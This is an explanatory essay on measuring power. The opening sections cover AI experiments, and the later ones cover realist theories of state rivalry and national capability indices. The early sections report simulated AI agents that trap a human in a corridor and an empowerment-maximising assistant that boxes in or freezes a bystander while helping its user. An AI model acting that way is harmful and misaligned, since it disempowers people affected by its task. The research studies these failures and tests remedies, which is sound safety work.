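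Blocking takes patience because the AI has to walk to the corridor first and collects the benefit over many later steps. At γ = 0.1, a reward two steps after the next one counts for only 1% as much as the next one, but at γ = 0.99 it counts for 98% as much. Harris and Suo were surprised that the signs of blocking appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

An AI with an unrelated goal would likely trap the human because, again, its rewards depend on both positions. By controlling where the human is, it can keep the pair in a state that gives it high reward. If its rewards depended only on its own position, it would gain much less from trapping the human, though it might still do so by accident if its highest-reward cell happened to be at the mouth of the corridor.

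### Negative correlation and a fixed total

None of these correlations is close to what a fixed total would require. If σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the two powers across states, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{total})=\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2+2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A$$

This is zero only if ρ is −1 and the two standard deviations are equal, or if neither agent's power varies. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.5, the total varies exactly as much as either agent's own power. It would vary 96% as much at −0.54, the strongest correlation in the maze, and 117% as much at −0.32.

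The rivalry is also one-sided. The AI's power is nearly independent of the human's position, so a human who moves to a better cell usually takes almost nothing from the AI. An AI that moves to a more open cell tends to gain at the human's expense, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the AI's power depended only on its own cell, a correlation of −0.54 would mean that at least 29% of the variance in the human's power came from the AI's position. Positional power should fall when a rival's means grow, and the only means these agents have is freedom of movement. The human's power does fall when the AI can move more freely, but the AI's power is mostly unaffected by the human's freedom of movement.

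An average over all states can also hide rivalry in particular states. Harris gives the example of two friends playing the building game *Minecraft*. Their powers may be positively correlated over the whole game because each is better off when the other is, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't have it. The correlation also doesn't account for how often the agents would reach each state.

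### What Harris and Suo say about their limits

Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on examples, and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They think the negative correlation for independent goals is robust but acknowledge that they could be wrong. All their rewards are drawn uniformly and independently for each state, whereas real-world rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest. The AI's behaviour during the human's training also mattered, since in early tests a human who had learned beside a predictable partner was easier for the AI to exploit than one who had learned beside a random partner.

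Readers questioned Harris about the learning order. One asked how the measure would apply to chess, where a player with pieces in the centre seems to have a kind of power. Harris replied that the measure was of little use for two roughly equal opponents, since it could only describe a human playing against a superintelligent AI. He agreed with another reader that the set-up models a distant limit better than the transition period, when people can still adapt.

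A third reader imagined two agents who want to build the same house but can't see what the other is thinking. Each might protect itself to make sure the house gets built, and they might end up fighting over materials. Harris said that this case was also mostly outside the model, because the AI knows everything relevant about how the human behaves, and the human never considers that the AI exists. The perfect correlation for identical goals therefore depends on the AI fully understanding the human.

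Harris and Suo later released their code as a toolkit called POWERplay. The simulations that followed mostly use another measure of power.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

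Here p(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the next state S' that learning the action A removes. An agent with four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, because log₂ 4 = 2. If two of the doors lead to the same room, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If every door leads to a room chosen at random, it has 0 bits.

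In that last case, option-value power would still be 1/2 with uniform rewards, because the agent still ends up in some state, and the expected reward of that state is 1/2. Empowerment leaves out luck, much as Penrose's measure of voting power does. It also needs no list of goals, so it appeals to engineers who want a machine to help someone without guessing what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* argues, however, that a purely information-based number has no clear meaning in terms of the goals a person can attain.

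### Helping one person at another's expense

The previous section's study of an assistant helping a user while a bystander is present first appeared as *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). In its test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, the user starts hemmed in by boxes. Both people have to reach a star, and in some of the worlds they have to touch a key first. They can stand on the star at the same time, and each gets a separate reward, so their goals do not conflict.

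Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do. In two worlds, it had a body and could push boxes next to it, and in one of these it could also pull them. In the other two, it had no body and could move any box, and in one of these it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. The assistant did not know either person's goal. It tried to raise either the user's empowerment, estimated by simulating random moves, or one of three simpler stand-ins, such as the number of positions the user could reach.

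The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment with all four objectives and in all four worlds. In one world, it pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, trapping the bystander. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. An assistant that could only push boxes was less useful to the user but harmed the bystander about as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander learned to do so increasingly often during training, presumably because the user cannot walk through the bystander and a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the way.

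The researchers then generated 110 variations of the hallway world by moving the key and the star. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The four exceptions all had the star in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. The results show that the assistant can harm one person while helping another even when the two people's goals don't conflict. They are weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere, because the researchers had designed the hallway to produce it.

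A later version of the paper states when this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, counting its later effects. Compare a trained assistant with a reference assistant, and let η be how much more often, in total, the trained one picks trade-offs. If everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε, then the bystander's loss is at least

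$$\eta\,\delta-\varepsilon$$

Closing a bottleneck is a trade-off if it gives the user more control and leaves the bystander with fewer places to go. If the trained assistant picks three more trade-offs, each taking 0.2 bits from the bystander, and its other behaviour gives back at most 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits overall.

The result mostly follows from the assumption that the assistant prefers trade-offs, and it does not predict how often they will be available. It also allows the user's gain to differ widely from the bystander's loss, as it did with the box in the hallway.

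### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to fall short, but in the 106 worlds where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward. The user collected less reward than with an assistant devoted to the user alone, so the researchers doubt that the new assistant is good help for the person it is supposed to serve.

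In one world that the paper shows in detail, both people had more empowerment and more reward with an assistant that maximised the sum of their empowerment than with one that acted at random. The total was therefore not fixed, and the choice is between a larger total shared by both and a larger amount for one of them.

With a plain sum, a large gain for the user can outweigh the bystander's complete loss of control. Heitzig and Potham's rule for protecting a person's last choice would guard against that, but *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves the test to a companion study. Adding more bystanders would also make any such objective harder to compute, since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

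### Groups in which every agent adapts

The people in Disempower-Grid and the human in the 2022 experiments can't adapt to the learning agent. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let all the agents respond to one another. They treat the agents like radio transmitters sharing the air, where each agent's actions are a signal to its own future and the other agents' actions are interference. The method adjusts each agent's signal in turn until none can gain more empowerment by changing its own, which is a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions there is only one such equilibrium, which removes the difficulty that Harris and Suo avoided.

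A simplified version with two agents and a single quantity for each to control shows what the measure does. Let p₁ and p₂ be limits on how strongly the agents can act, n the noise in the first agent's sensor, and h the strength of the second agent's interference. The first agent's empowerment in bits is then

$$\mathcal{E}_1=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{p_1}{n+h\,p_2}\right)$$

If h is 0, the agents are in separate rooms, and both gain when both get stronger. If h is 1 and the sensor noise is negligible, only the ratio of p₁ to p₂ matters. Two equal agents then have 0.5 bits each, even if both double their strength. If one is three times as strong as the other, the stronger has 1 bit and the weaker has about 0.2. The measure then passes both tests of positional power, although the total has risen from 1 bit to about 1.2. Strong physical interference can therefore make an agent's empowerment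 depend on its strength relative to its rival's without fixing the total.

Shah and colleagues tested the full method on two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic cord. Each agent could turn only its own hinge and tried to keep as much control as possible over its own angle, which in practice meant swinging upright. When one agent was much stronger, it stood upright and held the other down through the cord. When they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, and each had high empowerment, though usually less than an agent that dominated the other.

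When the right-hand agent tried to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent could stand up even if it was too weak to do so alone. It succeeded over a wider range as the right-hand agent grew stronger. An increase in one agent's strength can therefore help or hinder the other, depending on what the first agent is trying to do.

The largest simulation had 125 agents moving like a flock of birds, each tending to turn the way its neighbours were heading. With only this tendency, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily because no agent could do much to change its own heading. When every agent also steered to keep its own empowerment high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. The number of agents was the same in both cases, so total empowerment was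 also higher.

In another run, 99 agents steered to empower a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

These agents plan from a known model of the world and do not learn from experience. Each chooses its next move assuming that the others will do nothing for the moment, so the equilibrium applies more to how empowerment is measured than to how the agents behave. Li and Dennis, who measure power as the harm one agent could do to another, trained teams in which every agent learned. They proved that an equilibrium always exists when agents are penalised for being vulnerable to one another, and they tested two training methods in small games and in two versions of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Both methods produced teams whose members had less power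 over one another. The proof also covers agents with partly conflicting interests, which the experiments did not test.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies empowerment in *Crafter*, a simple survival game that, unlike grids and pendulums, has resources to gather and things to build. The method counts the skills an agent could carry out from where it stands and trains the agent to reach places where that number is high. This was enough to make an agent build a house. The agent was the only one being trained, so it had no rival for the materials.

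## What realists mean by relative power, and the models behind it

All of an agent's skills count as power when it is alone in a survival game, but rivals' skills may cancel them. Thomas Hobbes therefore defines power as the excess of one person's power over another's. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he argues that one person's power hinders the effects of another's, so "equal powers opposed, destroy one another". For example, a door doesn't move if two equally strong people push on opposite sides of it.

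In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes lists the present means that make up a person's power. Some are natural, such as strength and prudence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, help a person acquire more power. He thinks the greatest human power is that of many people united by consent, as in a state, so powers can add up as well as cancel out.

The next chapter connects the two definitions. Hobbes sees in all mankind a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which he attributes to insecurity as well as greed. Even people who would be content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more. Two neighbours who want nothing from each other may therefore still compete for weapons.

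### From anarchy to the pursuit of power

John Mearsheimer makes a similar argument about states in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states. Realists call this condition anarchy.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change.
4. Survival is a state's main goal, because it can't pursue any other goal once it is gone.
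5. States are rational. They consider how others will respond and what will follow from their own actions.

No single one of these assumptions makes states aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together they make states fear one another and rely on themselves, since a state under attack has no higher authority to turn to for help. The safest position is to be much stronger than any rival, so states look for chances to shift the balance of power in their favour. They also can't know how much strength they will need in twenty years. A state therefore stops seeking power only when it is a hegemon, a state that dominates all the others. Mearsheimer thinks that oceans prevent any state from achieving global hegemony, and that the United States is the only modern state to dominate its own region.

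Power in this argument means material capabilities, and states want more of them than their rivals have. In Mearsheimer's account, a state would choose a smaller gain that put it ahead of a rival over a large gain that gave the rival even more.

Kenneth Waltz starts from the same anarchy, but argues in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states' first concern is to keep their position, not to maximise power. States seek at least to survive and at most to dominate everyone, but power is a means to security, and too much of it can lead others to arm and join forces. Waltz's view is called defensive realism and Mearsheimer's offensive realism.

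The two disagree mainly about how other states react when one state grows stronger. Suppose three states have 10 units of arms each, and a side's chance of winning a war is its share of the arms involved. One state grows to 15 units. Against either rival alone, its chance rises from 50% to 60%. If the other two unite against it, its chance is only 43%, so growing has made it less safe. If one of them joins it instead, they have a 71% chance against the third.

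*Bandwagoning for Profit* argues that if states draw together against a neighbour that gains, conquest isn't worthwhile, and interventions far from home tend to unite local states against the great power. If states instead gravitate to whoever is rising, small defeats can set off larger ones, and a great power may be wise to defend places of little value in themselves. The article notes that scholars have traditionally expected states to draw together against the rising power, while practitioners have expected them to join it.

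Mearsheimer accepts that threatened states sometimes unite, but argues that each would rather leave the fighting to someone else, which gives an aggressor time. He also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times. This is evidence that attacking often succeeds, but weaker evidence that it makes states safer, because states choose which wars to start and some of the winners may have been safe already.

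Another objection is that anarchy is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why states fight at some times and cooperate at others (Miller 2024, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*). An explanation must also include something that changes, such as the cost of war or the balance of arms.

### Writing the rival into a state's goals

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars argued over whether states pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever leaves them better off, or relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Joseph Grieco defended the relative view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He called states "defensive positionalists", because in his view they care most about preventing others from improving their relative capabilities. He wrote a state's utility as

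$$U=V-k(W-V)$$

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to gaps. Grieco held that k is always above 0, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that this formula does not match Grieco's description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse to cooperate if its partner would gain more. But under the formula, a state that expects 25 units from a deal accepts it even if its partner expects 60, as long as k is 0.7, because its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero. Small gaps also hardly matter unless k is very large.

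Lieshout's more basic objection is that Grieco ignores the status quo. A state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses, which may be much worse than zero. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

Grieco's formula also measures gaps, which can change differently from shares of power. If a deal doubled the capabilities of two states with 30 and 10 units, their shares would stay the same. But the weaker state would gain 10 while its rival gained 30, so the weaker state's utility would be 10 − 20k, and it would refuse the deal if k were above 1/2. If each state gained 10 instead, the gap would stay the same and the stronger state would accept, although its share would fall from 3/4 to 2/3. The formula therefore fails the test of proportional growth, as Hobbes's excess does.

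The Open University's *China and the USA* uses ratios instead. If China's economy grows faster than America's, the American lead shrinks, so China's gain is America's loss. States that cared only about such ratios would agree only to deals that left the ratios unchanged. But many realists expect states to worry about relative gains mainly when they face a powerful and hostile rival.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) tested how much difference these worries would make. He defined a state's utility as its own payoff minus r times its rival's. Dividing Grieco's utility by 1 + k gives the same formula, V − rW, with r = k/(1 + k), so a k of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 0.41.

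At r = 1, any two-player game becomes zero-sum, since each player's utility is the negative of the other's. The two utilities add up to (1 − r) times the total payoff. As an example, the table shows a stag hunt, in which each player does best if both cooperate and worst if they cooperate alone. The first player's utility is listed before the second's.

| Choices | r = 0 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
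| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 3 | −1.5, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Only the second cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, −1.5 | 3, −3 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

At r = 0, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player whose partner cooperates gets 4 − 4r by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so defecting is better once r exceeds 1/4. Defecting is always better against a defector. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma between r = 1/4 and r = 1. Both players defect, and their combined payoff falls from 8 to 4.

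Cooperation can remain the best choice at a larger r when the game has less conflict. If two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 2 while the defector gets 3, cooperation is best for both players until r reaches 1/2. Snidal concluded that relative gains matter much less when the original game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

A large r need not prevent agreement if states can keep negotiating. In *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* (Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation), 海老名 (Ebina, 2022) simulated two governments that repeatedly bargain over two issues. Both issues start at 3, the best compromise is 0.5 on each, and each government may appoint a negotiator tougher than itself. When governments ignored each other's gains, both issues reached 0.50 after ten rounds. When they gave the rival's gain a weight of 0.9, the issues reached 1.07 after ten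 rounds and 0.54 after fifty. At a weight of 1, neither issue moved. However, governments with a high weight gained little from each round by their own standards, so they might well have stopped long before the fiftieth.

### More than two states

Snidal also found that concerns about relative gains weaken as the number of states grows. In a simple version of the argument, each state's utility is its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. Suppose two states can make a deal that gives each of them 1. If they are the only states, the deal leaves their utility unchanged. If there is a third state, the average gain of the others is 1/2 for each state in the deal, so its utility rises by 1/2. With ten states, it rises by 8/9. In the three-state case, the state left out loses 1, so states that care about their relative position have a reason to join deals.

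Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that this kind of analysis depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. The averaging in the simple version is open to doubt because it assumes that a state pays equal attention to all the others, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other far more closely than they watched anyone else. If a state cares about only one rival, adding small states changes nothing. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states dominate international politics.

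### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Grieco and Snidal both put concern about the rival into the state's utility. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, thought it didn't belong there. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and explain its behaviour by the market it is in. Miller points out that scholars of relative gains instead changed their assumptions about what states want, so no evidence about behaviour could settle their dispute.

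The states in Powell's model care only about their own absolute payoffs. They play more than one round of a game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and they can also go to war. If the losses from fighting would be too large for war to be worth starting, a state can safely let its partner gain more. If those losses would be small, the partner may use its larger gain to win a war, so the state has to care about the difference in gains.

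A much simpler game shows the mechanism. States A and B each have 10 units of means. A deal would give A 1 unit and B a larger gain. Afterwards, either state may attack. If one does, each side loses an amount c, and the winner takes everything. Each state's chance of winning is the square of its means divided by the sum of both squares, so a small lead in means gives a somewhat larger lead in the odds.

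If B gains 6, the states have 11 and 16 units. B then has 59% of the total but a 68% chance of winning a war. It would therefore expect about 18.3 units minus c from war, compared with 16 from peace, so it attacks if c is below about 2.3. A would then expect 8.7 units minus c, which is worse than the 10 it would have had without the deal. The table shows the most A can let B gain from a deal that gives A only 1 unit.

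| Cost of war to each side | Largest gain for B that A can accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 10.6 |
| 11 or more | Any gain |

A never wants B to do badly. But A refuses a deal when its losses from war would be small and accepts the same deal when they would be large, so an observer would think A cared about relative gains in the first case but not in the second. Grieco's k should therefore be explained by the losses war would bring. According to Miller, Powell made this point in 1994, arguing that scholars had mistaken an effect of states' security problems for a cause.

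Whether a state attacks also depends on how decisive its advantage is. If A's chance of winning equaled its share of the means, a war would on average leave each side with what it already had, minus the cost, so no state would attack, however large its lead. Powell (1996) states the general rule that the probability of war depends on the difference between the current division of benefits and the division states expect from fighting. Nobody fights while that difference is smaller than the cost of war.

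The refusal in this example is wasteful, since the deal would have added 7 units to the world. If B handed over 2.5 units at once, each state would have 13.5 and neither would want to attack. This would not work if B could pay only later, because by then it would be strong enough to keep the money. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004), large and rapid changes in relative power cause this kind of waste even when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

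The territory that states bargain over can also change their relative power. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that repeatedly bargain over territory, and each division determines their odds of winning a war in the next period. A hill overlooking a border may be worth a great deal to both states even if its soil is poor, because holding it improves their odds in a war.

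Miller goes further, arguing that all gains are relative because states bargain over goods they can only divide. When China and India reaffirmed their existing border arrangement in 1993, China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a dividend, separate from the division. Miller is right that the land can only be divided, but its value to its owners need not be zero-sum. For example, when two agents divided four secure sites, their total power was higher with two sites each than with three and one. The dividend may also be the larger part of a deal, as it is for A and B.

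### Whether institutions can help

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy, and that institutions help them do it. Miller quotes a later summary by Keohane and Lisa Martin, who say that institutions provide information, make agreements easier to reach and commitments more credible, and help states return favours. They accept that realist claims hold under some conditions, which they say their own theory identifies.

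Grieco replied that liberals misunderstand anarchy. Liberals worry that a partner may cheat, but realists also worry that a partner may keep its word and grow stronger. In the example, State B honours every term of the deal and then attacks, so an institution that only detects cheating would not protect A.

A could benefit from an institution that raised the cost of war. If that cost went from 1 to 4, A could accept a gain for B of more than 10, instead of only 3. Whether institutions can do this is an empirical question. Mearsheimer doubts that they can, arguing in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that they mostly reflect the distribution of power among states. Miller thinks neither side says enough about how anarchy makes cooperation fail, as realists claim, or how institutions make it succeed, as liberals claim.

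Repeating the game doesn't solve A's problem either. Miller notes that a threat to defect later is empty if one player can eliminate the other, because elimination would end the game.

### Growth, conflict and concentration over time

Recent models let the prize, or the means of winning it, change over many rounds. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, study two agents who own shares of a pie. In each round, an agent either enlarges the pie by a fixed amount ω or tries to increase its share by κ. If both try to increase their shares, neither succeeds.

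Growing the pie is worth more to an agent with a large share, and taking a larger share is worth more when the pie is large. By their rules, an agent with share s that thinks only about the current round stops contributing once

$$\kappa(\pi+\omega)>s\,\omega$$

where π is the size of the pie. Suppose the shares are equal, ω is 1 and κ is 1/16. Agents then stop contributing once the pie is larger than 7. If it starts at 0.5, it grows to 8.5 in four rounds and never grows again. If κ is 1/8, so that it's easier to take from the other, growth stops at 4.5.

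Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that patient agents do no better. The threat of endless conflict is weaker here than in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that takes a larger share can defend it forever and loses only future growth. As the pie grows, the amount an agent can take increases while the future growth it would give up stays the same, so eventually it defects. Both agents foresee this, so they stop cooperating earlier.

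This is close to what Turner imagined for Ogre and Giant, who grow peacefully for a long time and then come into conflict. Total power is not fixed while the pie grows. After growth stops, neither agent can do better than defend its share, so total power in each round equals the size of the pie. Delgado-Vega and Lee apply the model to factions in organisations, interest groups and competing firms. States differ from these agents in at least one important way, which is that they can destroy one another.

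*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) treats power as an asset that raises a player's chance of winning conflicts over resources. The players are families or groups within one society. They build up power at increasing cost, and it wears away if they don't maintain it. A player's chance of winning depends on differences in power between players.

That last assumption has two effects. Closely matched players push each other to accumulate more power, which Papazyan calls the Red Queen effect. Players who are far ahead or far behind have less reason to try, which is the discouragement effect. With the S-shaped curve used earlier for fights over sites, a small addition of power raises a player's chance of winning about five and a half times as much when two players are level as when they are three units apart.

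In a small society, the first effect can keep players roughly equal. Papazyan proves that equality becomes unstable once the population is large enough, and only strong dictatorships and concentrated oligarchies remain stable. Snidal's result that adding states makes relative gains less important applies if all that changes is how each state compares itself with the others, but adding players can also concentrate power if they compete to accumulate it.

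The discouragement effect also counts against Mearsheimer's claim that states never have enough power, because a player far ahead has little to gain from getting further ahead. In an earlier two-player model by Daron Acemoğlu and James Robinson, which Papazyan extends, dictators end up with less power than they would have in an equal society because nobody competes with them.

### Opposed ends and contested means

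The theorem about fixed total power assumes that the players' goals are strictly opposed. Realists assume much less about goals. One state may want to build cathedrals and another to build irrigation, and neither has to care what the other builds. They become rivals because both need money, land and soldiers, and because either can use these against the other.

Grieco's and Snidal's formulas turn the second kind of rivalry into the first. If each state's utility is its own payoff minus its rival's, the utilities add up to zero whatever the states want to build. The proof that total power is fixed then works even if the states' underlying goals are independent, which was impossible when each player's reward depended only on its own goal. But the rivalry is an assumption in these formulas, whereas Powell's approach explains it. The formulas also require a common unit for comparing cathedrals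 with irrigation, which Powell's approach does not need.

Hobbes's point about security holds up well in option-value terms, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that can keep its means. Option-value power should therefore be higher for agents that others cannot rob. The claim that a rival's growth harms a state holds only if the rival can profitably use force, as when agents can seize sites. Gilpin's stronger claim, that one state's gain is always another's loss, is true of power shares and of some winner-take-all fights. It is false for states A and B when war uses up a lot of resources, since a deal can then raise the power of both.

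Option-value power does not imply that states should maximise relative power. The measure ranks situations but ignores what a state must give up or risk to reach them. That risk matters a great deal in a bid for hegemony because additional options bring diminishing returns. Lieshout uses a similar law of diminishing utility to explain why states don't devote everything to security.

Suppose two states have ten options each, and a state can use only its best one. A secure state's power is 10/11, or 0.91. Capturing its rival's options would raise this to only 20/21, or 0.95. In an evenly matched war where the loser gets nothing, each state's expected power is about 0.48, so a secure state would be foolish to start one.

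Mearsheimer would reply that no state is secure. If our state faces an even chance of losing everything, its power is about 0.45. Doubling its options would add only 0.02, but raising its chance of winning from 50% to 90% would add 0.36. Diminishing returns to options therefore give a threatened state no reason to stop arming. But arms also have diminishing returns. If the state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' arms and its rival has 10 units, going from 10 units to 20 raises that chance from 50% to 67%, and the next 10 units raise it only to 75%.

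The case for attacking first depends on how likely the rival is to attack. Suppose our state wins half the time if it strikes first, but only 40% of the time if it waits and the rival strikes. Ignoring other costs of war, striking first is better only if the rival is at least 82% likely to attack. If the rival is growing so fast that waiting would cut our state's chance of winning to 10%, the threshold is still 53%. These thresholds are high because conquest adds few useful options. If a state could use all its options at once and add up their values, any chance of attack would justify striking first. Mearsheimer assumes only that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, which is much weaker than assuming that an attack is more likely than not.

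## What measurements of state capability show

Political scientists have measured states' material capabilities for decades. The best-known measure comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on wars and their causes. It appears at first to support Gilpin's view that one state's gain is another's loss, because one state's score can rise only if other states' scores fall.

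### An index made of shares

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the newest release, covers 1816 to 2022. It records six things for every state in every year: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, converts each of these into a share of the world total and averages the six shares. If $x_{ik}$ is the amount of component k that state i has, then

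$$\text{CINC}_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

China already led the ranking in 2007, with a score of 0.199. The United States had 0.142, India 0.073, Japan 0.043 and Russia 0.039, so these five states held about half of the world's capability by this measure. The index is still widely used, and Williams remarks in *The Balance of Power and War* that it is hard to find a study of conflict that does not use it.

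The example below has only two states.

| Component | State A | State B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Urban population (millions) | 12 | 28 | 0.3 |
| Iron and steel (million tonnes) | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Energy (units) | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Soldiers (thousands) | 200 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Military spending (billions) | 35 | 15 | 0.7 |

A's score is the average of the last column, 0.45, and B's is 0.55. If both states doubled everything in the table, their scores would not change. A would have, for example, 40 million of 200 million people and 24 million of 80 million city dwellers, which are the same shares as before. The scores would also stay the same if a war destroyed half of everything on both sides. They always add up to 1 because the formula divides each state's amount by the total for both, just as writers on voting divided each voter's influence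 by the sum of all voters' influence.

The same arithmetic can make states look like rivals in statistical work. With two states, the correlation between their scores over time is −1 whenever the scores change. With n states whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between pairs is −1/(n − 1), or −1/4 for five states. This pattern can appear even among states that have never had contact.

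A state's score can also change when its own capability stays the same. If two states have 30 and 10 units of capability and a new state with 10 units joins the data, the older states' shares fall from 3/4 and 1/4 to 3/5 and 1/5. Correcting an error in the data can also change other states' scores. Because of a typing error, an early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. Correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05 and raised the other states' combined score by the same amount.

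According to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a guide to software for conflict research, the highest capability score on record is that of the United States in 1945. American industry had grown during the war, while bombing and invasion had wrecked much of the industry of Germany, Japan and their neighbours. The score does not distinguish American growth from losses elsewhere.

Newer indices keep the same basic design. *Relative National Power Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) describes three indices, each giving every country's share of power in the international system. The choice of components still matters a great deal. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) found that Chinese capabilities overtake American ones before 2060 in 26 of its scenarios, most often in the early 2040s, whereas China was already ahead in 2007 according to CINC.

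### Predicting who prevails

A share can still be useful if it predicts who wins. Researchers usually test this with the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the two opponents' combined score. For China against the United States in 2007, the ratio was 0.58.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. It did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to combine the same underlying data into the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which estimates how likely each side is to win and how likely a stalemate is. This score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did.

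The new score's improvement over guessing can be ten times the ratio's and still be modest. If the ratio removed 1% of the error that guessing leaves, the new score would remove only about 10%.

Much of the ratio's poor performance must come from how it is calculated, since the new score predicted the same disputes better using the same data. Averaging the components equally makes a million farmers interchangeable with a certain tonnage of steel, and using a ratio treats a two-to-one lead as equally important for small and large states. Some of the poor performance may also arise because states facing certain defeat usually give way before a dispute starts, which would leave mostly disputes whose outcome was hard to foresee.

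Carroll and Kenkel's better measure also changed a finding about war. When they repeated an earlier study with it, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had the most power. This result fits Powell's argument that war depends on the gap between what states have and what they could win by fighting. Carroll and Kenkel also repeated 18 other analyses that had used the ratio as a background variable, and the new score usually improved the fit.

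In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that gross domestic product (GDP) and military budgets exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations. These are gross figures, which don't subtract what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. Beckley proposes counting net resources, which are what remains after these costs, and approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

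Suppose state P has 100 people who produce 2 units each, and state Q has 20 people who produce 5 each. P's GDP is 200 and Q's is 100. If each person needs 1.5 units to live, P has 50 units left over and Q has 70. Beckley's shortcut, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, gives the same ranking, with 200 × 2 = 400 for P and 100 × 5 = 500 for Q. A state with twice its rival's GDP scores lower on the shortcut if it has more than four times as many people.

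Beckley discusses the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, in which Britain repeatedly defeated China. He notes that China's GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's, and that China's army had 800,000 troops against the 7,000 that Britain sent. Britain never overtook China in GDP, but it was far ahead in GDP multiplied by GDP per person.

A second case is Japan's war against China from 1937. CounterPunch (2019), a political magazine, summarises Beckley's explanation: China had more people, a sizeable economy and a big army, but Japanese industry was more than three times as productive. This case is less clear than the Opium Wars, because Japan had taken many of China's main cities by 1939 but had not made China surrender. Whether Beckley's measure matches the outcome therefore depends on the date at which one judges the war.

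Beckley finds that the net measure predicts the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over 200 years more accurately than gross measures do. It also improved the fit of most of the published studies in which he tried it. The total of his measure can grow, because the measure is not a share. If everyone in P and Q produced twice as much, P would score 1,600 and Q 2,000.

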